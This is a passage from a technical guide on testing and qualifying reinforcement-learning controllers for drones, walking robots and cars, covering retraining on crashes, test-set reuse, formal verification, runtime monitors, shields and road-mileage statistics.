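The slides do not give the number of flights. If the team flew 20 before retraining and 20 after, successes rose from 11 to 19, and chance would produce so large a rise less than 1% of the time. Even so, the 95% upper bound on the new agent's failure rate would be 21.6%. With 10 failures in 200 flights, which is also a 95% success rate, the bound would be 8.3%.

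The slides also give no result for the retrained agent in calm air, where most flights take place. In the earlier example, the service flies 60% of the time in still air and 1% at 9 m/s. If the improvement applies at 9 m/s, it reduces the overall failure rate by 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 percentage points. A rise in the still-air failure rate from zero to 0.67% would cancel this gain. Twenty flights in still air would probably not reveal such a rise, since an agent with that failure rate has an 87% chance of completing all of them. Ruling it out at 95% confidence would take about 450 still-air flights without a failure.

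The published results also do not include a count of separation violations after retraining, although the new penalty was meant to reduce them. The results therefore suggest that the agent got better at passing a tree in wind, but they cannot show whether it became safer overall.

### Retraining a walking robot on its crashes

Kang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment as part of their comparison of fuzzers. They used only the simulated two-legged robot, because the car in the valley was too simple and retraining the driving agent would have taken more than a month.

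For each of the six test methods, the team collected the crashes from 12 hours of testing and split them into single time steps. It then built a training memory of 10,000 steps from these crashes and 90,000 from the agent's original training. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, so crashes supplied about 53% of the training examples. The team made 50,000 small updates to the agent's weights from this memory, without any new walking. It then ran the same test method for another 12 hours from the same starting cases, and tested each new agent on 1,000 random cases held out of the retraining. The original agent had failed 1.6% of those cases.

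| Source of the crashes | Crashes before | Crashes after | Change | Failures on held-out cases | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | −8.1% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | −19.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | −14.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | −11.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | −41.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

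The agent retrained on QDFuzz's crashes had by far the largest fall in crashes when tested with QDFuzz again, at 41.5%, but it failed 19 of the 1,000 held-out cases, three more than the original agent. Three extra failures could easily be chance. However, if its failure rate on the held-out cases had also fallen by 41.5%, it would have failed only about nine of them.

A *regression* is a case that the agent handled before retraining and fails afterwards. If the regression figures are shares of all 1,000 cases, 15 of the QDFuzz agent's 19 failures were new and four remained from the original 16, so retraining fixed 12 cases and broke 15. The SeqDivFuzz agent's failure rate stayed at 1.6% because retraining fixed 14 cases and broke 14 others. If the simulation involves chance, some of these changes might have occurred without retraining. Running the original agent twice on the same cases would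 show how many results change by chance.

Kang and colleagues warn that retraining on crashes from G-Model, CureFuzz and random testing may make the agent worse. In their own figures, however, held-out failures rose after retraining on crashes from random testing, CureFuzz and QDFuzz, but fell after retraining on those from G-Model.

The team also tested every retrained agent with all six methods. The next table shows the change in the number of crashes compared with the original agent, with one row per retrained agent and one column per test method.

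| Retrained on crashes from | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
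| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

After the agent was retrained on the crashes CureFuzz had found, CureFuzz found as many crashes as before, and random testing found 47.8% more. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes produced an agent that did better under all six testing methods. Kang and colleagues think this is because SeqDivFuzz discards repetitive cases.

QDFuzz's count fell by more than half after retraining on the crashes of four other methods, a larger fall than retraining on its own crashes produced. Its 41.5% is therefore poor evidence that its crashes are especially good training material. The experiment also had no control agent that received the same number of updates on ordinary experience alone.

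Crash counts are a questionable measure. The agent retrained on random crashes had 8.1% fewer crashes in 12 hours of random testing but failed 2.6% of the random held-out cases, up from 1.6% before retraining. The two results may conflict because the crash count depends on how many tests fit into 12 hours, and the paper does not report that number for this experiment. A team should compare failure rates on the same cases before and after retraining.

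### Training against an adversary

Developers can also search for failures during training. In *adversarial training*, a second agent disturbs the machine, its commands or its sensor readings while the first agent learns to cope. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that an unregulated adversary can produce disturbances so large that they dominate the training and make it unstable.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander trained in three stages. The lander first learned to land from random starting positions, then with random disturbances, and finally against an adversary that trained in alternation with it. The adversary could push the lander, misalign its thrust and make its engine less efficient. These disturbances had to change gradually and stay within the same limits as the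 random ones. The adversary's reward was the lander's final distance from the pad. It still found sequences of disturbances that seriously reduced the accuracy of the agent trained on random disturbances.

After training against the adversary, the lander coped better with strong disturbances but lost some precision under milder ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues recommend mixing calm, random and adversarial episodes throughout training. Their lander received the exact size of each disturbance as an input, so a real lander, which would have to estimate it, might benefit less.

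In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) compared robustly trained agents with ordinary ones in a simulated kitchen where an agent controls two cooks. They disturbed the kitchen by making up to three changes before the start, such as putting an onion on an empty counter. Without any disturbance, agents trained with RADIAL, an existing method for resisting small input errors, scored between 20% and 45% less than ordinary agents on six kitchen layouts.

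Agents trained with Wang and Liu's own method scored 5% to 16% more than the ordinary agents in undisturbed kitchens. The method first trains the agent to act in a disturbed kitchen much as it would in a normal one, and then begins the adversarial training. Without the first step, a badly disrupted agent may earn no reward and so learn nothing.

Other studies also found little or no loss of performance in undisturbed conditions. The drone controller in *ARMOR* (2025), which was trained to withstand physical attacks, matched a conventional controller when there was no attack. The cars that Fan and colleagues trained against an adversary still completed every undisturbed left turn, at an average of 12.57 m/s compared with 13.11 m/s for an ordinary agent. Their training also limited actions that looked likely to cause a collision when the sensor readings were correct. Whether robustness training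 reduces performance thus depends on the method and the task, so a team has to measure the effect on its own agent.

### Testing the new agent

Retraining produces a new agent, so none of the bounds calculated for the old one still apply, even if the change is small. Kang and colleagues retrained with a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and their new agents still failed between 9 and 20 of the 1,000 held-out cases that the original had handled.

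It may seem wasteful to discard a large test of the old agent. As with simulated and real flights, its results can still support a bound if the team adds *r*, here the probability of a regression:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + r$$

Suppose the old agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the team runs both agents on 300 new cases without finding a regression. The 95% bound on *r* is 1%, so the bound on the new agent's failure rate is 1.1%. If the new agent completed all 300 cases, those cases alone would give a bound of 1%. The old test is therefore more useful for showing where to look for failures than for bounding the new agent's failure rate.

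The team should keep three sets of cases apart:

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development failures | Crashes from searches and earlier tests | Diagnosis and retraining |
| Regression set | Cases the old agent handled, and variations on the failures it was retrained to fix | Checking every new version for lost skills |
| Acceptance set | Unseen episodes drawn from the expected conditions of use | Calculating the bound for the final agent |

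The regression set should include variations on the training cases, such as the same tree moved by 20 cm, because an agent may learn to handle those exact cases and still have the underlying weakness. *Kintsugi* (2026) describes a method for repairing a robot's written rules. The method accepts a change only if it improves the target task without harming a protected set of other cases. A team could apply the same criterion to retrained agents.

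Once the developers have seen the cases an agent failed in an acceptance test, those cases count as development failures. For the delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues tested, these cases would include the starts within 0.3 m of an obstacle, so the independent testers would need new cases for the next agent.

### How a bad agent passes a reused test

Suppose an agent fails in 10% of all cases, and the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%. To pass, the agent has to complete all 59 cases in the acceptance set. It has a 0.2% chance of passing on its first attempt.

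The developers then see which cases failed, usually about six, and retrain the agent until it handles them. Assume that this fixes only those particular cases and breaks 1% of all the cases the agent handled before. When the team runs the same 59 cases again, the chance that none of them has broken is at least 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%. If one has, the developers fix it and try again. After three rounds of retraining, the chance that the agent has passed is at least:

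$$1 - (1 - 0.99^{59})^3 \approx 91\%$$

By then, the agent's true failure rate has risen from 10% to nearly 13%, because each round of retraining broke more cases than it fixed. If every attempt had used 59 new cases, the chance of passing at least one of the four attempts would have been about 0.4%.

In a simulator, new acceptance episodes are quick to generate, so there is no good reason to reuse old ones. On hardware, a team may be unable to run a new set for every version. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes how to protect a reused test set by reporting results only in coarse steps and correcting for the total number of versions tested. In the simplest case, the testers tell the developers only "pass" or "fail" and allow at most ten attempts. Dividing the permitted 5% error probability by ten raises the required number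 of failure-free cases from 59 to 104. This protection no longer holds once the developers see a failed case.

Repeated updates can also lower the standard gradually. If each new version may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth update could be five points worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this decline "bio-creep" and reports that it occurred regularly in simulations when the approval policy did not control the overall error rate. Each new agent should therefore have to meet the original pass mark, however it compares with its predecessor.

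### When to restrict use instead

Some failures persist however often developers revise the controller. In one task in *Kintsugi*, a simulated robot had to open a door or a cabinet. After 38 attempted repairs, it still succeeded in no more than two of 20 trials. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the robot's motor controls could not produce the narrow movement the task required, so further changes to the controller's rules were unlikely to help. Failures can also persist after a neural network is retrained if the motors are too weak or the sensors miss the danger.

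A team should stop retraining if a reference controller with full information fails in the same conditions, or if several rounds have broken about as many cases as they fixed. It should also set a maximum number of rounds in advance, because it will be tempted to try again each time an agent narrowly fails.

Restricting use works best when failures occur in conditions that the operator can recognise before the flight. For the drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues offered a wind limit of 4.5 m/s as an alternative to retraining. In the example service, this limit would cancel 1% of flights and remove half of all failures. About 0.45% of the remaining flights would still fail, so the limit would meet a pass mark of 1% but not 0.1%. The operator would also need a wind forecast for the whole route and a plan for gusts stronger than forecast.

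If the failures are spread across ordinary conditions, no useful restriction will remove them. The team then has to change the hardware, choose another kind of controller or reject the agent.

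## Formal proofs and limits enforced in operation

To enforce the wind limit in its operating manual, a drone needs a component that measures the wind and intervenes in time. The margin this component needs depends partly on the evidence for the limit. Engineers use "safety bound" for three kinds of evidence with different assumptions.

| Kind of bound | Example for the forest drone | What it assumes |
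|---|---|---|
| Tested range | The agent got past the tree in every flight at up to 2.25 m/s | The successes were not luck, and conditions between the tested ones are no worse |
| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, it fails in at most 13.9% of flights at 2.25 m/s | Flights are independent, and future ones come from the same conditions |
| Proof | From any start in a given region, in any wind below a given speed, it never comes within 0.25 m of the trunk | The model of the drone, its sensors and the wind covers everything that can happen |

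Nobody has published a proof for the forest drone, so the last example is hypothetical. A proof excludes the failures that a statistical bound allows for, but only in the model. If the real motors respond more slowly than the modelled ones, the proof does not apply to the real drone.

### Passing a whole set of states through a network

A test runs the agent from one starting state. *Reachability analysis*, a common form of formal verification, follows a whole set of states at once:

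1. Choose a set of starting states.
2. Pass the set through the network, layer by layer, to get a set that contains every action the agent could take.
3. Put the states and actions into the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set includes an unsafe state. If not, return to step 2.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) points out that calculating the exact set of outputs is NP-hard for a common type of network, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools therefore calculate an *enclosure*, a larger set with a simpler shape that contains the exact one. Checking the enclosure won't miss a violation, though it can raise false alarms.

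Suppose a drone flies through a gap between two trees and keeps its 0.25 m separation as long as it stays within 1 m of the centre line. It starts up to 0.4 m off the line, on either side. Its distance from the line is *e*, and a tiny invented network with two hidden neurons chooses the sideways movement *u* for the next step:

$$h_1 = \max(0, e), \quad h_2 = \max(0, -e), \quad u = -0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2, \quad e' = e + u$$

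Whatever the value of *e*, the movement comes to −0.5*e*, so the drone halves its distance from the line at every step.

The simplest enclosure uses intervals. If *e* lies between −0.4 and 0.4, each hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.4, and *u* lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding the intervals for *e* and *u* puts the next position between −0.6 and 0.6, although the true range is −0.2 to 0.2. The calculated range is too wide because it includes a drone 0.4 m to the right moving another 0.2 m right, a movement the network commands only when the drone is on the left.

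| Step | True distance from the line | Plain intervals | Intervals that track dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ±0.40 m | ±0.40 m | ±0.40 m |
| 1 | ±0.20 m | ±0.60 m | ±0.30 m |
| 2 | ±0.10 m | ±0.90 m | ±0.23 m |
| 3 | ±0.05 m | ±1.35 m | ±0.17 m |

By the third step, the plain interval extends past the 1 m limit, so the proof fails even though the drone is within 5 cm of the line. The result is "unknown" and is not evidence against the agent.

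The last column comes from a method that tracks how *u* depends on *e*. Where a neuron's input ranges from −*l* to *l*, the method replaces the function max(0, *x*) with the band between the lines 0.5*x* and 0.5*x* + 0.5*l*. Most of the dependence on *e* then cancels correctly, and only the width of the band adds error. Wendl and colleagues use *zonotopes*, which apply this idea in many dimensions.

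Splitting the starting set also helps. If the tool analyses the left and right sides separately, then on each side one neuron is always off and the other passes its input on unchanged, so the tracked calculation becomes exact. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of dimensions, since cutting each of six dimensions into ten parts gives a million pieces.

### Barrier certificates and probabilistic model checking

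Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps. A *barrier certificate* can cover an unlimited number. It is a function *B* of the state that meets three conditions:

$$B(x) \le 0 \text{ at every start}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \text{ in every unsafe state}, \qquad B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(x') \le 0$$

Here *x*′ is any state that can follow *x*. A system that starts with *B* at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state. For the drone in the gap, *B* can be |*e*| − 0.4. The drone halves its distance from the line at each step, so gusts that push it 0.2 m sideways each time cannot take it beyond 0.4 m. The method needs equations of motion, a limit on the disturbances and a suitable function *B*. Finding *B* is much harder for a real aircraft than for this example.

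*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability that a system meets a requirement. It needs a finite list of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and a requirement written in a formal logic. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, applied it to an agent crossing a grid of 36 cells while a second agent tried to collide with it. Among other things, they calculated the probability that the agent would reach the goal within 100 steps. The answer is exact for the model, but the model's states included only the agent's own positions, so it could not represent how the agent reacts when its opponent is in a particular neighbouring cell.

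Adding more detail makes the list of states very long. A drone model with 12 variables and only ten values for each has a trillion states.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, reduce the number of decisions that need checking. For every state in the model, their method calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any agent could have. It then:

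1. finds the states in which the choice of action makes the most difference to safety;
2. checks what the agent does there;
3. removes the actions that the agent did not choose, and recalculates both probabilities.

Once the lowest probability for a state meets the requirement, the agent is proved safe when starting from that state, even if nobody has checked most of its other decisions. For example, a drone might move one cell at a time, in any direction, on a grid of 10,000 cells, where a tree fills a four-by-four block. The drone can enter the tree only from the 20 cells surrounding it, so checking that the agent never does so from those cells is enough to prove that it won't hit the tree from anywhere else on the grid.

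A real drone has momentum, so its states must include speed, which makes the ring of critical states much larger. For large models, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test only some in each group. This is faster but can miss unsafe behaviour, so passing the test no longer proves that the agent is safe.

### Training agents that are easier to prove safe

Some agents are easier to verify than others, and training can make use of this. At each step, Wendl and colleagues' training method encloses all observations within ε of the true one and calculates the resulting set of actions. In the simpler of their two versions, training increases:

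$$Q(s, c) - \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\sum_i \ln(w_i)$$

*Q* is the estimated return, *c* is the centre of the set of actions, *w*ᵢ is the width of the set along dimension *i*, and η sets how much the width matters. The agent learns to give similar commands for similar observations, which keeps the enclosures small.

On small control tasks, including a drone that moves only up and down, the team could verify these agents for observation errors up to nine times larger than for agents trained in other ways. Agents trained against specific attacks resisted those attacks, but their proven worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary agents. Adversarial training is therefore no substitute for a method designed for formal proof. A poor proven result does not show that an agent is fragile, however, because the enclosure may be loose.

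The simpler version took 58% to 85% longer to train. The agents were also more cautious, and the drone took longer to reach its target height.

The annual ARCH competition compares tools that verify controllers in a loop with the machines they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes two agents for a simulated robot that must drive round an obstacle, one with ordinary training and one with set-based training.

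| Tool | Ordinary agent | Set-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result reported | 33 s |

CROWN-Reach had to split the starting area into 640 pieces for the ordinary agent but only 25 for the set-trained one. Each proof covers six seconds of driving that starts inside a square 0.2 units wide.

### A proof covers only the property checked

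*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, checks an agent that uses 61 laser measurements to park a simulated car. The paper uses Marabou, a tool that turns a network and a property into constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. For three scenes close to other cars, it specifies six dangerous combinations of throttle, steering, brake and gear. Marabou showed that the agent produced none of them.

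Each check fixed the input to one of three recorded observations, so running the network once on each recording would have given the same answers. The team left proofs covering a range of situations for future work. To study sensor noise, the team drew 1,000 random samples for each test. In one test, the agent gave the dangerous output in 11% of cases. At higher noise levels, the agent often stayed still instead.

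The six properties also leave gaps. In one scene with a car behind the agent, one check covered reversing with a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5, and the other covered 0.75 and above. An agent that reversed at 0.6 would have passed both.

Assumptions about people and timing can also change a result. The 2026 competition included a network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In one starting situation, two tools proved that the aircraft stayed apart if the pilot always chose the middle of the allowed range of accelerations, but found a near-collision if the pilot chose the worst acceleration in that range. Three tools proved a pendulum controller safe when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds, as specified, but the fourth assumed continuous updates and found a violation.

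### How large a controller can current tools verify?

The networks in the 2026 competition had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers had at most 12 inputs and six outputs. The tools performed very differently on a simulated quadrotor, whose controller had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and had to bring it to a set height within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller would do this. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the problem into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions.

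Small networks can also be hard to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report that nobody has yet verified an agent trained by reinforcement learning to dock a spacecraft, although its network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons and the spacecraft's equations of motion are simple. CORA's enclosure of the reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with distance. The choice of starting states probably contributes, because in the worst one the spacecraft is moving at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, which leaves the enclosure almost no room to grow. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was halved.

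Frequent decisions also make proofs harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to cover 500 control steps, and each step can add error. CORA proved this controller safe for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

Tools can handle larger networks when they check the network alone, without the machine it controls. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call scaling to larger networks an open problem. One tool, NNV, has a method that scales better, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, which is sensible because a false proof is much worse than none. Even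 correct tools can differ in details of arithmetic, and the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one computer's hardware but not on another's. A team should therefore check any borderline result on the computer that will run the agent.

The docking agent has about 67,000 weights, while the three agents in the fuzzing study by Kang and colleagues had between 134,000 and 1.5 million. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale as a current obstacle, along with the limited range of properties that tools can express and the difficulty of building a correct and useful model of the environment. For the forest drone, that model would have to include laser reflections from branches and turbulence behind trunks. A team is more likely to be able to prove something about a small part of the system, such as the controller that brakes the drone in an emergency.

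### Using tests and proofs together

Tests can show with little computation where a proof is impossible. CORA starts by simulating random runs, and if one breaks the requirement, it confirms that violation instead of attempting a proof. For an aircraft controller in the 2026 competition, three tools found a violation within seven seconds.

If the agent fails from a starting state in the model, no proof can cover a region that contains that state. The team can shrink the region or retrain the agent, but it should first check the requirement. For example, a drone that starts 0.2 m from a trunk breaks the 0.25 m rule before the agent acts, so no agent could pass and the starting region needs to change.

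Testers can use successful tests to choose where to attempt a proof. The best places are around groups of similar flights that all stayed well clear of the trees, because an enclosure can grow there without including an unsafe state. Flights that cleared the trees by only a few centimetres are poor candidates. If the tool returns "unknown" for parts of the region, testers should fly more episodes there, since those parts may contain a failure that random testing missed.

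A proof for part of the operating conditions also reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the pass mark is one failure in 10,000 flights, and a proof covers the conditions of 80% of flights. All failures must then come from the other 20%, where the agent can fail up to once in 2,000 flights and still pass. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 5,990 flights in those conditions without a failure, compared with 29,956 flights without the proof. This reduction depends on the 80% figure being right and the model being accurate enough for the proof to hold on the real drone.

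### From a tested envelope to an enforced limit

A *runtime monitor* watches the system in operation and warns or intervenes when a limit is near. It can hand over to a *fallback controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that might slow the drone down and land it. The handover has to begin before the drone reaches the edge of the tested envelope:

$$c_{\text{switch}} = c_{\text{edge}} - \epsilon - r\,t$$

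In this formula, *c* is the condition being measured, ε is the largest measurement error, *r* is how fast the condition can get worse, and *t* is the time needed to detect the change and complete the handover. Suppose the edge is a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, the measurement can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the wind can rise by 0.4 m/s every second, and detection and handover together take two seconds. The monitor then has to act at 3.2 m/s.

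This margin can interrupt flights that the written limit allows. In the earlier delivery example, a written limit of 4.5 m/s would cancel only the windiest 1% of flights, but a monitor that acts at 3.2 m/s would also interrupt the 9% that meet wind of 4.5 m/s. To keep those flights, the team would have to show that the agent meets the pass mark at up to 5.8 m/s.

Without a wind sensor, the forest drone's monitor would have to estimate the wind from tilt and drift, which increases ε. A sudden gust can also build faster than any monitor can respond, so the fallback controller has to handle wind well beyond the agent's envelope.

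The same reasoning gives a speed limit. To stop 0.25 m short of an obstacle, the drone has to detect it at a distance of at least:

$$d = 0.25 + \epsilon + v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A drone flying at 15 m/s needs 14.7 m to stop, assuming a sensor error of 0.2 m, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 10 m/s². If its range-finder reaches only 10 m, the monitor has to keep the speed below about 12 m/s. The same calculation applies to position errors, which grow when satellite navigation degrades.

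The monitor also needs a lower threshold for handing control back to the agent, for example after the wind has stayed below 2.5 m/s for 30 seconds. Otherwise the two controllers might alternate every few seconds in wind close to the limit. Testers should trigger the handover at random moments, including in the middle of a sharp turn, because a fallback controller that works from level flight may fail from a turn. The team is now qualifying the agent, the monitor and the fallback controller together, so a failure counts against the pass mark whichever part caused it.

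### Shields and safety filters

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks every action before the machine carries it out and replaces those it considers unsafe. One type uses a barrier certificate and picks the permitted action closest to the agent's choice:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\,|a - a_t^{\pi}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(x_{t+1}) \le 0$$

Suppose the drone in the gap is 0.3 m to the right of the line and the agent commands a move of another 0.5 m to the right. The barrier is 0.4 m from the line, so the filter allows a move of only 0.1 m.

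Another type of shield limits the total risk in an episode. The shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining safety budget by the number of remaining steps to set the limit for the next action. With a budget of 20 for 100 steps, the first action may use up to 0.2. If the agent has used 15 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.1. The shield tightens the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

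On four simulated driving tasks, this shield cut the average collision rate of the same trained agent from 8.2% to 0.7%. One collision in about 145 episodes would still fall short of most pass marks for a vehicle that carries people. With the shield, the smallest distance to other vehicles or to the edge of the track shrank by 17% to 36% in the conditions for which Tomashevskiy reports distances. The shield could therefore make a minimum-separation requirement harder to meet, even though it reduces collisions.

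The remaining collisions are compatible with Tomashevskiy's mathematical guarantee, which limits the estimated risk of each action and makes two assumptions. Shields commonly fail when one of them is false:

- *A safe action is always available.* As in the earlier example of the wall, a drone may already be too close to stop. The shield has to act before that point, so it must look further ahead than the next step. Tomashevskiy's shield chooses the action with the lowest predicted risk, which can still be above the limit.
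- *The risk estimate is accurate.* If the shield uses the same range-finder as the agent, both will miss the same thin branch. A separate sensor helps only if it can detect what the first one misses.

A shield can also be too strict. A drone forbidden to move towards any obstacle could hover between two trees until its battery runs out. An agent trained without the shield may also reach states it never encountered in training, because the shield keeps changing its actions. Testers should therefore record how often the shield intervenes and what happens in the seconds afterwards.

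### Warning a person in time

Some monitors call for human help instead of changing the action. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety margin as the number of consecutive random actions an agent could take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. Calculating the margin directly requires simulating many futures, so they ran the simulations in advance and related the results to a measure that is quick to compute, such as the difference in probability between the agent's most and least preferred actions.

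For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments the monitor rated most critical, those with the smallest margins, contained 47% of its losses. A supervisor who watched only those moments could prevent at most about half of the losses, and only by reacting fast enough. The margin measures how much damage a mistake would do, not how likely the agent is to make one.

### A crash predictor at a realistic crash rate

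Kang and colleagues used the crashes from their fuzzing study to train monitors that predict whether a simulated two-legged robot will fall. Each monitor received 25 time steps of observations and actions, taken from immediately before the crash or, for successful runs, from a random point. The team trained one monitor on the crashes from each of the six test methods, then tested each monitor on the crashes from the other five. Accuracy was above 95% in 21 of these 30 cross-tests.

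Crashes made up 30% of the cases in this data, but the robot had failed in only 1.6% of episodes in random testing. At that rate, 10,000 episodes contain 160 crashes and 9,840 successful runs, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows results for four of the cross-tests, recalculated from the published accuracies and false-alarm rates.

| Trained on, tested on | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Crashes caught, of 160 | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
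|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqDivFuzz, random testing | 99.8% | 0.23% | 160 | 23 | 88% |
| Random testing, CureFuzz | 93.2% | 0.24% | 124 | 24 | 84% |
| SeqDivFuzz, G-Model | 96.3% | 3.76% | 154 | 370 | 29% |
| CureFuzz, G-Model | 95.0% | 5.16% | 153 | 508 | 23% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how useful these monitors are. Most alarms from the monitor with 93.2% accuracy are true, but it misses more than a fifth of the crashes. The monitor with 95.0% accuracy catches nearly all of them, but more than three-quarters of its alarms are false. Several other cross-tests recorded no false alarms. Judging by the percentages, each test seems to have included about 420 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

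These figures also assume that the monitor makes one prediction per episode, but in operation it would have to keep checking. An episode of 300 steps contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps. If false alarms in different windows were independent, a rate of 0.23% per window would affect 2.7% of successful episodes, and only 37% of the best monitor's alarms would be true. For the worst monitor in the table, only 3% of alarms would be true.

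The monitor may also warn too late. The simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so the last 25 steps cover half a second, and by the end of it the robot is probably already falling. Kang and colleagues do not report how early the monitors could have raised the alarm. Before relying on such a monitor, a team should run it continuously on complete episodes drawn from the conditions of use, and count an alarm as useful only if the fallback controller can still prevent the crash.

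## Adapting the procedure to road vehicles

A car partly creates the conditions it meets, because other drivers may brake or speed up when it changes lanes, whereas a tree stays put when a drone swerves. Serious crashes are also very rare per mile, so testers can't easily count them. When a car does use a reinforcement-learning agent, the agent usually makes only some of the decisions, while other software tracks the traffic and handles emergencies.

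### Where companies use reinforcement learning

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained an agent to drive by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The simulator gives the agent the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A real car would need separate software to work these out from its cameras and other sensors.

Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a planner that samples possible paths, chooses among them with a hierarchy of rules and refines the choice by mathematical optimisation. The planner contains no reinforcement learning, but in a joint study, researchers from Stanford and Torc used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the truck crash (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*).

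For road vehicles, a team has to qualify the whole driving system and test the agent again after an update to the software that detects other vehicles.

### Why miles alone cannot qualify a new version

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a self-driving car would have to travel to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers do. The calculation is the same as for test episodes without a failure, except that deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, so the chance of driving *m* miles without one is *e*⁻ʳᵐ. For 95% confidence, the distance needed is:

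$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{r}$$

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published the latest official fatality rates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) and, for the first half of 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
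|---|---|---|
| Rate used by Kalra and Paddock | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January to June 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

The rate for 2026 as a whole may turn out higher, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05.

A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of covering 294 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail this test. If the team allows for one death, it needs 465 million miles.

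Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reports driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, it would need about 17 months to cover 294 million miles, and it could not change the software during that time. By then the version would be out of date, and it would have been tested on the public.

### Waymo's crash record

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the company's September 2026 update. Even if no one had died in a crash involving these cars, that total would fall just short of the distance in each row of the table.

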